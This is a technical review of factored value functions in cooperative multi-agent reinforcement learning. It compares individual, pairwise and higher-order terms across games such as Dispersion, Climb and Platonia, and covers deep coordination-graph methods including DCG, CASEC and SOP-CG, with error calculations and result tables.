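Castellini and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times. In each run, they trained the networks on 100,000 joint actions, drawn uniformly at random, and their rewards. A small network with 16 hidden units represented each term. Since these games have no state, the network's input was a constant, and it had one output for each combination of its group's actions, so it amounted to a table. Each model had one term for each agent, for each of the 15 pairs or for each of the 20 groups of three. A model with pairwise terms can also represent individual ones, and a model with three-way terms can represent both.

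The next table compares the mean squared errors that Castellini and colleagues measured with the exact minimums. They report only the measurements. The minimums are calculated from the rules of the games and the decomposition, assuming all actions are equally likely. For firefighting, the calculation also assumes seven houses in a row, each burning half the time, with one agent between each pair of neighbouring houses.

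| Game | Individual: measured | Individual: calculated | Pairs: measured | Pairs: calculated | Triples: measured | Triples: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.62 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.094 | 0.09 | 0.094 |
| Firefighting | 0.16 | 0.156 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Aloha | 4.78 | 4.781 | 0.91 | 0.914 | 0.07 | 0.070 |
| Climb | 0.58 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.254 | 0.17 | 0.156 |
| Penalty | 2.18 | 2.177 | 1.29 | 1.286 | 0.54 | 0.519 |
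| Platonia | 2.22 | 2.215 | 1.69 | 1.688 | 1.69 | 1.688 |

The networks came very close to the minimum, so almost all of the remaining error is truncation error. Only the triples in Climb and Penalty had clearly not finished learning.

### Where pairwise terms work well

In Dispersion, the reward stays the same if every agent switches groups. A parity function over an odd number of agents would change sign, so the reward's parts of orders one, three and five must all be zero. Individual terms therefore explain none of the reward's variance, which leaves an error of 0.62, and agents trained with them chose more or less at random, losing 1.7 of a possible 3 on average. Pairwise terms cut the error to 0.09, and three-way terms cannot reduce it further.

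| Agents in the smaller group | True value | Best fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.63 |

The fitted values are inexact but in the right order, and the trained networks ranked all 64 joint actions correctly.

A sparse version of Dispersion gives a reward of 3 when the agents split evenly and 0 otherwise. Castellini and colleagues noticed that the learned values resembled those for the ordinary game and suspected that the sparse rewards had caused the networks to learn the wrong values. The calculation shows a simpler reason for the resemblance, which is that the pairwise parts of the two games are identical, so the best fits differ only by a constant of 1.125. The error is much larger in the sparse game, at 1.41, but the greedy joint action is still an even split.

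The approximation loses accuracy in proportion to the number of pairs left out. Each of the 15 pairs in Dispersion accounts for about 0.035 of the variance. When Castellini and colleagues divided the agents into three separate pairs, the error was 0.52, as expected from this value.

In the firefighting problem, at most two agents can reach the same house, so there are no interactions among three or more agents. Pairwise terms reproduced every reward. Individual terms had errors only because they cannot represent the smaller benefit of a second firefighter at the same house, and they still identified about 700 of the 779 best joint actions across all patterns of fires.

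Aloha contains higher-order interactions. Its islands form a two-by-three grid, and whether a message gets through depends on three islands if the sender is in a corner and four if it is in the middle. Agents that explore at random usually interfere with each other, so sending has a low average value. With only individual terms, no agent sends and the team misses the best reward of 6. With pairwise terms, the two best joint actions get a value of 5.63 and rank first. Adding three-way terms reduces the overall error from 0.91 to 0.07 but doesn't improve the choice of joint action, because pairwise terms already lead to the right one.

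### A smaller error and a worse choice

Climb causes relative overgeneralization because action 0 is best if every agent chooses it but usually gives no reward during random exploration. The table below gives the calculated values for the best fit at each order, and its last column shows the true reward of the greedy joint action.

| Highest order included | Mean squared error | Value if all choose 0 (true: 6) | Value if nobody chooses 0 (true: 3) | Reward earned |
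|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | −1.21 | 1.01 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.23 | 2.12 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.72 | 2.62 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.01 | 5.21 | 2.99 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 6 |

Adding three-way terms lowers the error by more than a third but halves the reward. The trained networks also chose the best joint action with pairwise terms, but lost 3 units of reward with three-way terms.

This happens because the parts of different orders have different signs at the best joint action. Starting from an average of 0.27, the individual parts contribute −1.48, the pairwise parts +4.44, the three-way parts −3.95, the four-way parts +5.93 and the six-way part +0.79. Stopping after order three leaves the sum at −0.72 instead of 6.00. This error of 6.72 adds only 0.06 to the mean squared error, because the best joint action, in which all six agents choose action 0, is one of 729. The three-way terms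 offset it by fitting the other joint actions better.

Castellini and colleagues guessed that larger groups improve the values of other joint actions at the expense of the best one. The calculation supports this and also shows that longer training would not have corrected the choice. However, incomplete training did make the best joint action's value worse. The error they report for it implies that the trained three-way terms valued it at about −2.4, not −0.72. That joint action came up only about 137 times in 100,000 samples.

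In Penalty, pairwise terms reduce the error from 2.18 to 1.29 but produce a worse joint action than individual terms. With individual terms, all agents choose the safe action 1 and earn 3. With pairwise terms, the greedy joint action has three agents on action 1 and three on one of the other actions, which earns nothing. With three-way terms, the agents choose the safe action again.

One agent choosing action 1 is enough to avoid the penalty of −6, so each agent's individual part for that action is positive, at 0.50. When two agents choose it, much of the credit is redundant, so their pairwise part is −0.48. If all six choose it, the 15 pairwise parts add up to −7.2, which lowers the estimated value of a joint action worth 3 to −4.6. None of these models found either of the two joint actions worth 6. Only a network with a separate output for every joint action did, and it found one of the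 two on average.

### One sender among six

In Platonia, all three kinds of terms led to the worst possible choice. The exact values for the pairwise fit are:

| Agents sending | True value | Pairwise fit, each sends half the time | Pairwise fit, each sends one time in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.63 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.00 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.13 | 3.28 |

With uniform exploration, the greedy joint action is for nobody to send. Adding three-way terms does not change this, because the three-way parts of this game are zero. The pairwise fit made the right choice in the earlier example with three agents, but it fails with four or more.

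Castellini and colleagues attribute the failure to an imbalance. Any given agent stays silent in most of the joint actions that earn the reward, so silence looks better for every agent. Of the larger groups they tried, only groups of five, almost the whole team, reconstructed the rewards correctly. Groups of four should be enough for choosing a joint action, since their best fit gives a value of 3.94 to one sender and 2.81 to no sender.

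They also argue that a representation that does badly under uniform sampling is unlikely to do better when the agents' exploration changes over time. To test this, they trained on Dispersion with an exploration rule that favours joint actions with high estimated values, and the results hardly changed. Platonia is a counterexample to the general claim. If each agent sends independently with probability 1/6, the best pairwise fit ranks a single sender first, as the last column of the table shows. This holds whenever the probability of sending is below about 0.276. However, the truncation error, measured under the agents' own exploration, rises from 1.69 to 5.16.

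The improvement may not last once the agents act on it. Suppose agent 1 now nearly always sends and the others almost never do. The data then consist almost entirely of joint actions in which at most two agents deviate from this habit, and pairwise terms can fit all of those exactly. But as deviations become rarer, the best fit approaches a value of 90 for the joint action in which agent 1 stays silent and the other five send, although its true value is zero. A fit can therefore have a small error on the joint actions that agents usually take and still greatly overestimate others, and a search for the greedy joint action will find those overestimates.

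### Training each term separately

Castellini and colleagues compared training all terms jointly with a "mixture of experts", in which each network is trained to predict the whole team reward from its own group's actions. The value of a joint action is the average of these predictions. When each group contains one agent, this is independent Q-learning.

Averaging shrinks the parts of the decomposition by different amounts. With all pairs among six agents, it keeps one third of each individual part but only one fifteenth of each pairwise part. This doesn't harm the ranking in Dispersion, because only the pairwise parts matter at this order. The networks found all 20 best joint actions despite an error of 0.55. In Climb, the individual parts dominate, so the average favours avoiding action 0 and the team loses 3. A practical advantage of the separate networks is that they don't need to exchange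 information during training.

### The full joint learner

With six agents, a single network with one output per joint action learned Dispersion and Platonia almost perfectly. It fell behind the sum of pairwise terms as the number of joint actions grew.

| Game | Agents | Joint actions | Error: joint learner | Error: pairs | Best joint actions found: joint learner | Best joint actions found: pairs |
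|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 6 | 64 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dispersion | 9 | 512 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 162 of 252 | 252 of 252 |
| Dispersion | 12 | 4,096 | 19.48 | 0.17 | 210 of 924 | 924 of 924 |
| Aloha | 12 | 4,096 | 23.98 | 2.18 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Firefighting | 9 | 524,288 | 69.98 | 0.00 | 2,556 of 17,682 | 17,682 of 17,682 |

(The firefighting figures count every combination of a joint action and a pattern of fires.)

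The failures with twelve agents are poor evidence of how much data a joint table needs. Predicting zero for every joint action in Dispersion would give an error of 22.8, so the joint network had hardly begun to learn. Each of the 4,096 joint actions came up about 24 times and the rewards contain no noise, so a table that stored each observed reward would have been exact. Castellini and colleagues used the same learning rate of 0.00001 for every method to keep the comparison fair, and this was apparently too low for a network whose outputs each received so few updates.

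The firefighting result with nine agents is stronger evidence because 100,000 samples can cover at most 19% of the combinations, so memorizing the samples would leave most values unknown. The pairwise terms reproduced every value because they match the structure of the game.

Three-way terms also needed more training in larger teams. In Dispersion with twelve agents, the calculated minimum error is 0.17 for both pairs and groups of three, so the three-way terms could not lower it. In practice, they made the result slightly worse. Groups of three had an error of 0.20 and found only 774 of the 924 best joint actions on average.

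### From wrong values to lost reward

The loss from a single greedy choice is at most 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the fit. This error can rise while the mean squared error falls. In Climb, it rises from 2.77 for the best pairwise fit to 6.72 for the best three-way fit. In Penalty, it rises from 8.00 to 8.67 when pairwise terms are added to the individual ones. In both games, the greedy choice gets worse at the same step. For the three-way fit in Climb, the bound is 13.4, while the actual loss is 3.

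In longer tasks the agents may lose reward at every step. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived a limit on the total loss of a greedy policy and extended it to Q-learning. Suppose the approximation is within ε of the optimal Q-function for every state and joint action, and let L be the largest total loss from any starting state. The current choice loses at most 2ε. From the next state onwards the agents lose at most L, which the discount factor γ reduces to γL. Therefore L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives

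L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

The limit is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and 200ε when γ = 0.99. If the agents instead approximate the value of each state and use a known model to look one step ahead, the discount shrinks the errors before the agents choose, and the limit becomes 2γε/(1 − γ). The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give this limit with the warning that it is probably loose.

These bounds limit the loss that small errors can cause, but a truncated Q-function may still have large errors. In the example where Wang and colleagues found that additive values diverge, ε grows indefinitely, so the bound no longer limits the loss.

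Castellini and colleagues justify using one-step games by arguing that Q-learning turns each step of a longer task into the same kind of choice. A representation that cannot rank joint actions in a single state will probably have the same trouble in a long task. Success in one-step games is weaker evidence than failure, because these games do not test how errors build up over time.

### Bias from omitted interactions

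The same problem arises when one decision-maker chooses an action with several components, such as a combination of drugs. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) studies sums with one term per component and describes the effect of a missing interaction as omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a variable that matters, its estimates for the remaining variables absorb part of the missing effect.

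Their simplest case has two yes-or-no components. Suppose each of two drugs is worth 1 alone and the two together are worth 2 + β, where β is the interaction. With equal data on all four combinations, the additive fit misses every value by |β|/4. Each drug's estimated benefit is 1 + β/2, because half of the patients who received that drug also received the other.

| β | Neither: true | One drug: true | Both: true | Neither: fitted | One drug: fitted | Both: fitted | Loss |
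|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

The fitted values lead to the right choice whenever β is at least −1. Between −2 and −1, giving both drugs has the highest fitted value, although giving one would be better. Below −2, giving neither has the highest fitted value, because the dangerous combination makes two useful drugs look harmful. Dividing the rewards for the plant with two broken pumps by 6 gives β = −5/3, which is in the middle range, so both agents repair. Tang and colleagues conclude that dropping an interaction is safe when it reinforces the separate benefits of the components, and risky when it works against them.

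They also give conditions under which a sum of individual terms has no bias at all. Roughly, the task must behave like several separate tasks running in parallel. Each component of the action affects its own feature of the state, the rewards add up, and the policy chooses each component by looking only at the matching feature. The designer doesn't have to know what these features are. None of the conditions is strictly necessary, as Tang and colleagues show with small examples that violate them and still have an exact sum. If the conditions hold only approximately, the loss has a limit too. When the best approximation that meets them is wrong by at most ε_r in its rewards and ε_p in its total transition probabilities, planning with it loses at most

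2ε_r/(1 − γ) + γ ε_p R_max/(1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward. The squared term makes errors about what happens next especially costly over long horizons.

A biased model can still be the better choice when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues tested this with a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation, which makes eight combinations. The effects are not independent, since antibiotics also affect blood pressure in the simulator. One model summed individual terms for the treatments, and the other learned a value for each combination. Both learned from fixed records of treatment, with ten runs for each setting. When the records came from random treatment, the sum led to better policies with fewer than about 5,000 patient histories, but the other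 model overtook it with more data. More data reduce random error in both models but do not remove the sum's bias from the missing interaction.

The additive model kept its advantage longer when the records contained few examples of the best treatment. If the best combination never appeared, the full model did relatively poorly even with large samples, because it had no data on that combination. The additive model could estimate its value from the separate treatments. This is useful if the treatments combine as expected, but if they do not, the model can just as easily recommend an untried combination with harmful side effects.

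Tang and colleagues also applied both models to records of 19,287 intensive-care patients, with five dose levels each for fluids and blood-pressure drugs. High doses of fluids appear less often in the records, and the full model almost never recommended them. The additive model recommended them more often, as doctors did. The additive policy's estimated score was 91.6, compared with 90.3 for the doctors, on a scale where survival counts as 100. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 2.1, so this result does not establish that the additive policy would save more patients.

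## 2019 to 2025: pairwise terms in deep networks

Castellini and colleagues trained a separate network for every pair of agents, in games that mostly had no state. In a longer task, each pair would have to try its combinations of actions in many situations before its network could estimate their values. Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG), which Böhmer and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2020, instead uses a single network to compute the terms for all pairs, so the experience of one pair trains the model for every pair. This helped a great deal in hunting tasks that punish agents for trying to catch prey alone, but hardly at all in StarCraft. Much of the later research examined which pairs need a term.

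### One network for all pairs

DCG first summarises each agent's history of observations and actions as a vector hᵢ of 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, updates this vector after every new observation. Two small layers then turn the vectors into values. The layer f gives an individual term for each of an agent's actions, and the layer g gives a pairwise term for each combination of two agents' actions. The approximate joint Q-function is

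Q(h, **a**) = (1/n) Σ f(aᵢ; hᵢ) + (1/2|E|) Σ over edges {i, j} of [ g(aᵢ, aⱼ; hᵢ, hⱼ) + g(aⱼ, aᵢ; hⱼ, hᵢ) ]

where |E| is the number of edges in the coordination graph. Without edges, only the average of the individual terms remains, which is VDN up to a constant factor. The layer g is all that DCG adds to VDN, and the whole model has fewer parameters than QMIX. Because the recurrent network also receives each agent's number, it can learn different behaviour for different agents despite the shared weights.

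The formula uses g twice for each edge, once with the agents in each order, and averages the results because the network's output can depend on which agent is listed first. Suppose agent 1 holds a ladder while agent 2 climbs it. The network might output 6 with agent 1 listed first and 4 with agent 2 listed first, although both inputs describe the same event. The average is 5 in either order. If agent 2 holds the ladder and agent 1 climbs, that arrangement has its own average, so the model can still give a higher value to one assignment of roles than to the other.

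The function g takes both agents' histories as input, so a pairwise term can depend directly on the distance between the two agents. Factorized Q-learning, by contrast, computes each of its vectors from only one agent's state. The pairwise term does not use a third agent's observations.

With many actions, g needs many outputs. An agent on a StarCraft map with eight enemies has 13 actions, so a pair has 169 combinations. A pair tries only one of them per step, and most outputs go without an update for long stretches while the recurrent network beneath them keeps changing. Böhmer and colleagues therefore also test a low-rank version:

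g(aᵢ, aⱼ; hᵢ, hⱼ) = Σ for k = 1 to K of uₖ(aᵢ; hᵢ, hⱼ) vₖ(aⱼ; hᵢ, hⱼ)

The low-rank version takes 2K outputs per action, or 26 in total in the StarCraft example when K is 1. If K equals the number of actions, it can represent every pairwise term that the full version can.

### Searching for the greedy joint action

DCG finds the greedy joint action with the anytime version of max-plus, which returns the best joint action it has found. DCG also subtracts each message's average from that message, which often helps messages converge when the graph has cycles.

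For n agents with m actions each, k rounds take on the order of k·m(n + m)|E| operations. Eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions, but a round over all 28 pairs takes only about 2,350 operations. However, the search is not guaranteed to find the best joint action on a graph with all 28 edges.

Training uses the ordinary Q-learning error for the whole team, so it doesn't require dividing the reward among agents or edges. To compute the target, the search picks the next joint action and an older copy of the network estimates its value. When the search misses the best joint action, the target tends to be too low.

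### Eight hunters and eight prey

The main test has eight hunters and eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. A hunter sees the 5-by-5 block of cells around it and can move in four directions, stay put or try to catch an adjacent prey. If two hunters next to the same prey both try to catch it, the team receives a reward of 10, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. Eight hunters can make at most four catches, for a total reward of 40. If a hunter tries alone, the team receives a negative reward p as a penalty.

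Without a penalty, VDN did as well as DCG with all 28 edges. As the penalty grew, VDN became less reliable, and from p = −1.5 it failed completely. The earlier calculation for two hunters suggests why. At p = −1.5, an individual term favours catching only while the partner catches more than 11.5% of the time. A hunter that picks among six actions at random catches 16.7% of the time, but the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. If that calculation carries over, a hunter that had not learned to prefer catching after about 16,000 steps would after that try it too rarely for its partner's individual term to favour catching.

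At p = −2 the methods differed sharply:

| Method | Result at p = −2 |
|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning | Return of 0 |
| DCG, all 28 pairs | Near-optimal in every run |
| DCG, agents in a cycle (8 edges), line (7) or star (7) | Near-optimal in some runs, 0 in others |
| DCG without shared weights | Learned far too slowly |
| Pairwise terms without shared weights, all histories as input | Learned far too slowly |
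| QTRAN | Learned, but needed more samples |

The two versions without shared weights could represent the value of a joint catch as well as DCG could, but each of the 28 pairs had to learn from its own lucky catches. With shared weights, one catch by any linked pair raises the estimated value of catching together for all linked pairs. The hunters have the same abilities and the same task, so sharing weights could do little harm to accuracy here.

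Böhmer and colleagues suggest an explanation for the mixed results of the sparser graphs. On a line, edges connect only a quarter of all pairs. If the first catches, which happen by chance, are between unconnected hunters, the individual terms absorb the reward, and relative overgeneralization sets in before any pairwise term has been trained on a successful catch. The hunters then stop trying to catch, so later experience cannot correct the mistake.

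Low-rank terms sped up learning considerably at every K from 1 to 4, with no clear loss in the final return. This is plausible because a pairwise term in this task mainly has to represent whether both hunters catch. That event is a product of two yes-or-no factors, one for each hunter, so a single component is enough.

A catch requires two hunters, so the task suits pairwise terms. The results show that these terms can overcome relative overgeneralization, but not how well they would work if a catch required three hunters.

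### The hidden indicator

Pairwise terms can also help when the agents' actions hardly interact. In a second hunting task, a hunter can catch prey alone without a penalty, but a coin toss at every step decides whether the reward for a catch is 1 or −1. An indicator in a random corner shows the current result, and a hunter can see it only from the nine cells nearest that corner.

Hunters that act on their own observations have to find the indicator, herd prey into that corner and catch them there. With DCG, one hunter can stay near the indicator while others catch prey elsewhere, because each pairwise term takes both agents' histories as input. DCG with all pairs came close to the best possible return. The cycle, line and star graphs had lower returns, but clearly higher than those of VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and independent Q-learning. The pairwise methods without shared weights again ended up below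 DCG, although the one that received all histories at once led early on. Low-rank terms made little difference.

The payoff of a catch in this task depends on one hunter's action and on something another hunter can see. An individual term given the other hunter's history could probably represent this payoff too. The result is therefore evidence for sharing observations at run time, which VDN and QMIX do not allow, but much weaker evidence for terms that depend on two actions.

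### A joint value made of products

Böhmer and colleagues also compared DCG with a baseline modelled on Factorized Q-learning. It drops the assumption that agents are homogeneous and writes the joint Q-function as a sum of K products, each with one factor per agent:

Q(h, **a**) = Σ for k = 1 to K of c₁ₖ(a₁) × … × cₙₖ(aₙ)

The factors also depend on the agents' histories. The agents search for a good joint action by coordinate ascent from a random start, for at most eight rounds.

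With the whole team's history as input, this baseline learned nothing for any K from 1 to 1,024. Böhmer and colleagues then gave each factor only its own agent's history and shared the weights, as in DCG. With K = 64, this version learned the task with the penalty, but slowly and with very uneven results, which they attributed to the imperfect search. It still learned nothing in the indicator task.

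This is weak evidence against Factorized Q-learning itself, because the baseline was a richer function that is harder to learn and to maximise. Its products of eight factors are interactions of order eight, and two of them are enough to represent the odd-number reward, which the individual and pairwise terms of Factorized Q-learning cannot represent. Factorized Q-learning was also designed for hundreds of similar agents, while the baseline was tested on a team of eight.

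### Almost no gain in StarCraft

On StarCraft maps, DCG performed poorly with a separate output for each combination of actions, so the reported results use K = 1. Some versions add a term v(s) that depends on the full state and is used only during training. Because v(s) is the same for every joint action, it does not affect which one is chosen, but it means the other terms do not have to predict how the battle is going.

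| Comparison on six maps | Result |
|---|---|
| DCG and VDN | Similar on almost all maps |
| DCG and VDN, both with v(s) | Similar on all maps except seven Zealots against 32 Banelings |
| DCG with v(s) and QMIX | DCG better on MMM2 and faster on the Zealot map; QMIX better with three Stalkers against five Zealots |

On MMM2, a mixed-army map that the benchmark rates as super hard, the method with pairwise terms beat QMIX. VDN with v(s), which has no pairwise terms, did equally well, so the win is not clear evidence that pairwise terms help.

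In these experiments, the extra terms and the message passing did not slow learning. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that relative overgeneralization is probably not much of a problem on these maps. That seems right, since VDN would otherwise have failed as it did with the hunters. A unit that attacks alone in StarCraft still does useful damage, whereas a lone hunter only incurs a penalty.

The units' actions may still interact. With K = 1, a pairwise term is a single product, but representing the value of two units firing at the same enemy, whichever of the eight it is, takes a sum of seven products. DCG could therefore at best favour particular targets, depending on the units' histories. The search may also have missed better joint actions. No method in the comparison had terms for three or more agents, so the results on these maps do not measure the error from leaving those terms out.

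Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, followed up the suspicion about low-rank terms. They first learned a short vector z for each action by training it to help predict the next reward and observation. On MMM2 and on a map with five Marines against six, they then replaced DCG's low-rank terms with

g(aᵢ, aⱼ; hᵢ, hⱼ) = w(hᵢ, hⱼ) · [z(aᵢ), z(aⱼ)]

where the square brackets join the two vectors end to end. With all pairs linked, this version had smaller training errors than DCG and did much better. Wang and colleagues conclude that low-rank terms cause large estimation errors.

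But their formula cannot express interaction between two actions. The inner product with two joined vectors is the sum of one part that depends on aᵢ and another that depends on aⱼ, so each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do. The improvement must come from better estimates or from access to the other agents' histories. The gain from "pairwise" terms in StarCraft may therefore be of the same kind as in the indicator task.

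### Keeping the pairs whose terms vary most

Linking all pairs of agents is the safe choice when nobody knows which pairs matter, and Böhmer and colleagues recommend it then, but it requires more messages and makes the search harder. CASEC, by Wang and colleagues, computes terms for all pairs but runs the search on only some of them. For each action of agent i, it measures the variance of the pairwise term over agent j's actions, and the largest of these variances is the score of the edge between i and j. In every state, it scores the edges again and keeps a set share of them, those with the highest scores.

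The reasoning is that an agent can ignore a partner whose action barely changes the pairwise term. Wang and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the probability that removing the edge between two agents leaves their choices unchanged. The bound rises as the edge's score falls.

However, a high score does not always mean that two agents need to coordinate. Suppose one pairwise term is 10 when agent j chooses 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever agent i does. Another is 4 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. Their variances are 25 and 4, so the rule ranks the first edge higher, although an individual term for agent j could represent the same effect. CASEC also penalises variance in the pairwise terms during training, which favours moving such effects into the individual terms.

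Wang and colleagues tested the rule on six coordination tasks, this time with unrestricted pairwise terms. In Sensor, 15 sensors watch three moving targets, each scan carries a penalty of 1, and the team earns a reward only when several sensors scan the same target. CASEC kept 10% of the edges and scanned more targets than DCG did with every edge. When they removed edges from the trained DCG model, its performance did not change, so its pairwise terms had no effect on its choices. They suspect that one shared network could not learn accurate terms for so many pairs of unrelated agents.

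The share of edges that CASEC could drop ranged from 90% in Sensor to 30% in Gather. Gather extends the Climb game, in which the best reward requires every agent to choose the same action, so almost every pair matters. In Hallway, where groups of agents must reach a goal at the same moment without seeing each other, DCG with all pairs did better than CASEC with half of them.

### Graphs that allow an exact search

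CASEC's graphs can still contain cycles, so its search remains approximate. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, compared message passing with exhaustive search on fully linked graphs with random pairwise terms and three actions per agent. As the number of agents rose from 2 to 18, message passing found the best joint action less and less often, even with 100 rounds, where earlier methods typically used fewer than ten. They also prove that on fully linked graphs, even coming within a certain factor of the best value is NP-hard, and that this factor gets looser as the number of actions grows.

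The SOP-CG method allows only graphs on which an exact search is fast. One version splits the agents into pairs, so each agent has at most one edge. The other links all agents in a tree. Both versions allow at most n − 1 edges for n agents, so the method picks a new graph in every state. It takes the graph whose best joint action has the highest value, as if an extra agent chose the graph as its action. For pairings, a known matching algorithm finds this graph exactly in about n³ steps. For trees, SOP-CG adds one edge at a time, choosing the edge that most raises the value of the best joint action.

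Choosing the graph with the highest value favours graphs whose values are overestimated. To counter this in training, SOP-CG takes each joint action in the data and corrects the graph that currently gives it the highest value, which lowers the most optimistic estimate. Without this step, learning sometimes collapsed in a hunting task.

A one-step game shows the benefit of the exact search. The agents form k groups of three. In each round, only one randomly chosen group may choose action B. Each agent that chooses B reduces the team's reward by 0.5, but the team receives 2.5 if all three members choose it, so the best total is 1. SOP-CG with trees reached this total for every k from 2 to 7, while DCG's return was low from k = 5 (15 agents) onward because its search increasingly missed the best joint action.

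The reward in this game contains a three-way interaction, so neither method can represent it exactly. The choice survives the truncation all the same, as a calculation for one group with uniform exploration shows:

| Members choosing B | True value | Best fit, all three pairs | Best fit, two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| One | −0.5 | −0.81 | −0.5 or lower |
| Two | −1 | −0.69 | −0.38 or lower |
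| Three | 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

A tree can include only two of the three edges in a group of three agents, but two are enough. With seven such groups, SOP-CG learned to place 14 edges inside groups, the maximum for a tree. It also did well with groups of four.

In longer tasks, the best class of graph depended on the task. Pairings worked best in a larger hunting task in which two of 20 hunters had to catch each prey together. Trees worked best when ten slow agents had to surround three faster ones. In Sensor, SOP-CG's return was more than twice that of any rival, including CASEC and DCG. But restricting the graph hurt performance in a version of Aloha with ten islands, where DCG did better than SOP-CG when DCG had the true graph of neighbouring islands and an exhaustive search.

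Some newer work still links all pairs. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses one shared pairwise model for teams of up to ten agents that must reach target positions without colliding. The method damps the messages to stabilize them and learns separate pairwise values for reaching targets and for avoiding collisions. A weight chosen after training sets the balance between the two. Across the weights tested, the method achieved better combinations of coverage and safety than DCG, QMIX and other methods that need a new training run for each balance. It computes each pair's Q-learning target from that pair's best next actions, without considering the other pairs. The best actions for two pairs may require different actions from an agent they share, so the sum of these targets can be too high.

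### Edges that carry information

Two other methods learn a graph whose edges determine how much of one agent's observation reaches another. Neither has pairwise terms in the agents' actions.

*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) keeps every edge and gives it a weight. A network turns each agent's observation into a vector eᵢ. The weight of agent j for agent i is proportional to exp(eⱼ · W eᵢ), where W is a learned matrix and the weights for each agent i sum to 1. The method then uses these weights to mix the other agents' vectors into each agent's vector, and repeats this several times. The resulting vectors are inputs either to the agents' policies, which requires communication at run time, or only to the value estimate that guides training.

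In the hunting task with penalties, this method learned to catch prey reliably, and larger penalties led agents to give more weight to distant teammates. Li and colleagues also compared win rates on three StarCraft maps:

| Method | 8 Marines against 9 | 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 49% | 72% | 0% |
| DCG | 55% | 85% | 10% |
| QMIX | 60% | 95% | 5% |
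| Independent policies | 65% | 94% | 0% |
| Implicit graph, training only | 87% | 99% | 0% |
| Implicit graph, also at run time | 72% | 96% | 9% |

The independent policies and the implicit graphs use a policy-training method, while the first three rows use Q-learning. Part of the implicit graphs' lead over DCG comes from the training method, since independent policies also beat DCG on two maps. The independent policies are a fairer baseline, and the graph added 22 points over them on the first map. A test with cars at a busy junction isolated the effect of the weights. The success rate was 82% with learned weights, 72% with equal weights and 69% without a graph.

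*Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024) adds groups of agents with similar recent observations. It draws the weight of each edge from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the two agents' current observations, and the weights of edges inside a group vary together. An extra loss trains agents to behave like others in their group and differently from agents in other groups. The weights again control an exchange of information, and QMIX combines the resulting individual terms.

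Duan and colleagues report that their method had the best overall results on six StarCraft maps, ahead of QMIX, DCG, CASEC and the implicit graph. In tests on two of the maps, two groups worked better than none and better than giving each of eight agents its own group, which suggests that the groups matter. Training took 7.8 hours per million steps on a map with ten Marines, compared with 11.6 for DCG and 6.8 for QMIX.

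The covariance matrix of Duan and colleagues' distribution is the product of a single vector with itself, so one random number shifts every within-group edge in the team by the same amount, although they want edges in different groups to vary independently. A group changes who learns what from whom but adds no term for the joint effect of three agents' actions, even though they present groups as a way to capture higher-order relationships.

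### Deciding one after another

A search at run time lets identical agents settle on different actions, which shared information alone cannot do. Gupta and colleagues give the example of five drones, exactly two of which must climb to relay a signal. If each climbs independently with probability 0.4, exactly two climb only 35% of the time. Picking two drones in advance would solve this, but drones that must decide on the spot need some way to coordinate. Pairwise terms with a search are enough, because with a reward of 1 for success and uniform exploration, the best pairwise fit gives a value of 0.5 to two climbing drones and at most 0.375 to any other number.

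The drones could also decide in turn, each knowing what earlier ones have chosen. If every agent sees all earlier choices, the team can reach the best joint action without a search, but the last agent in a large team then has many choices to take into account. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) gives a rule for which earlier choices an agent can ignore. Agent i, the ith to decide, must see the action of every earlier agent that shares an edge of the coordination graph with i or with any agent after i.

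Ding and colleagues prove that a team following this rule cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. If no agent can improve the outcome by changing its reply to any combination of actions it might see, the joint policy is the best possible. Teams can get stuck when agents don't see each other's actions. For example, suppose three agents in a line receive a reward of 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. When all choose 1, no agent gains by switching alone. But if agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow.

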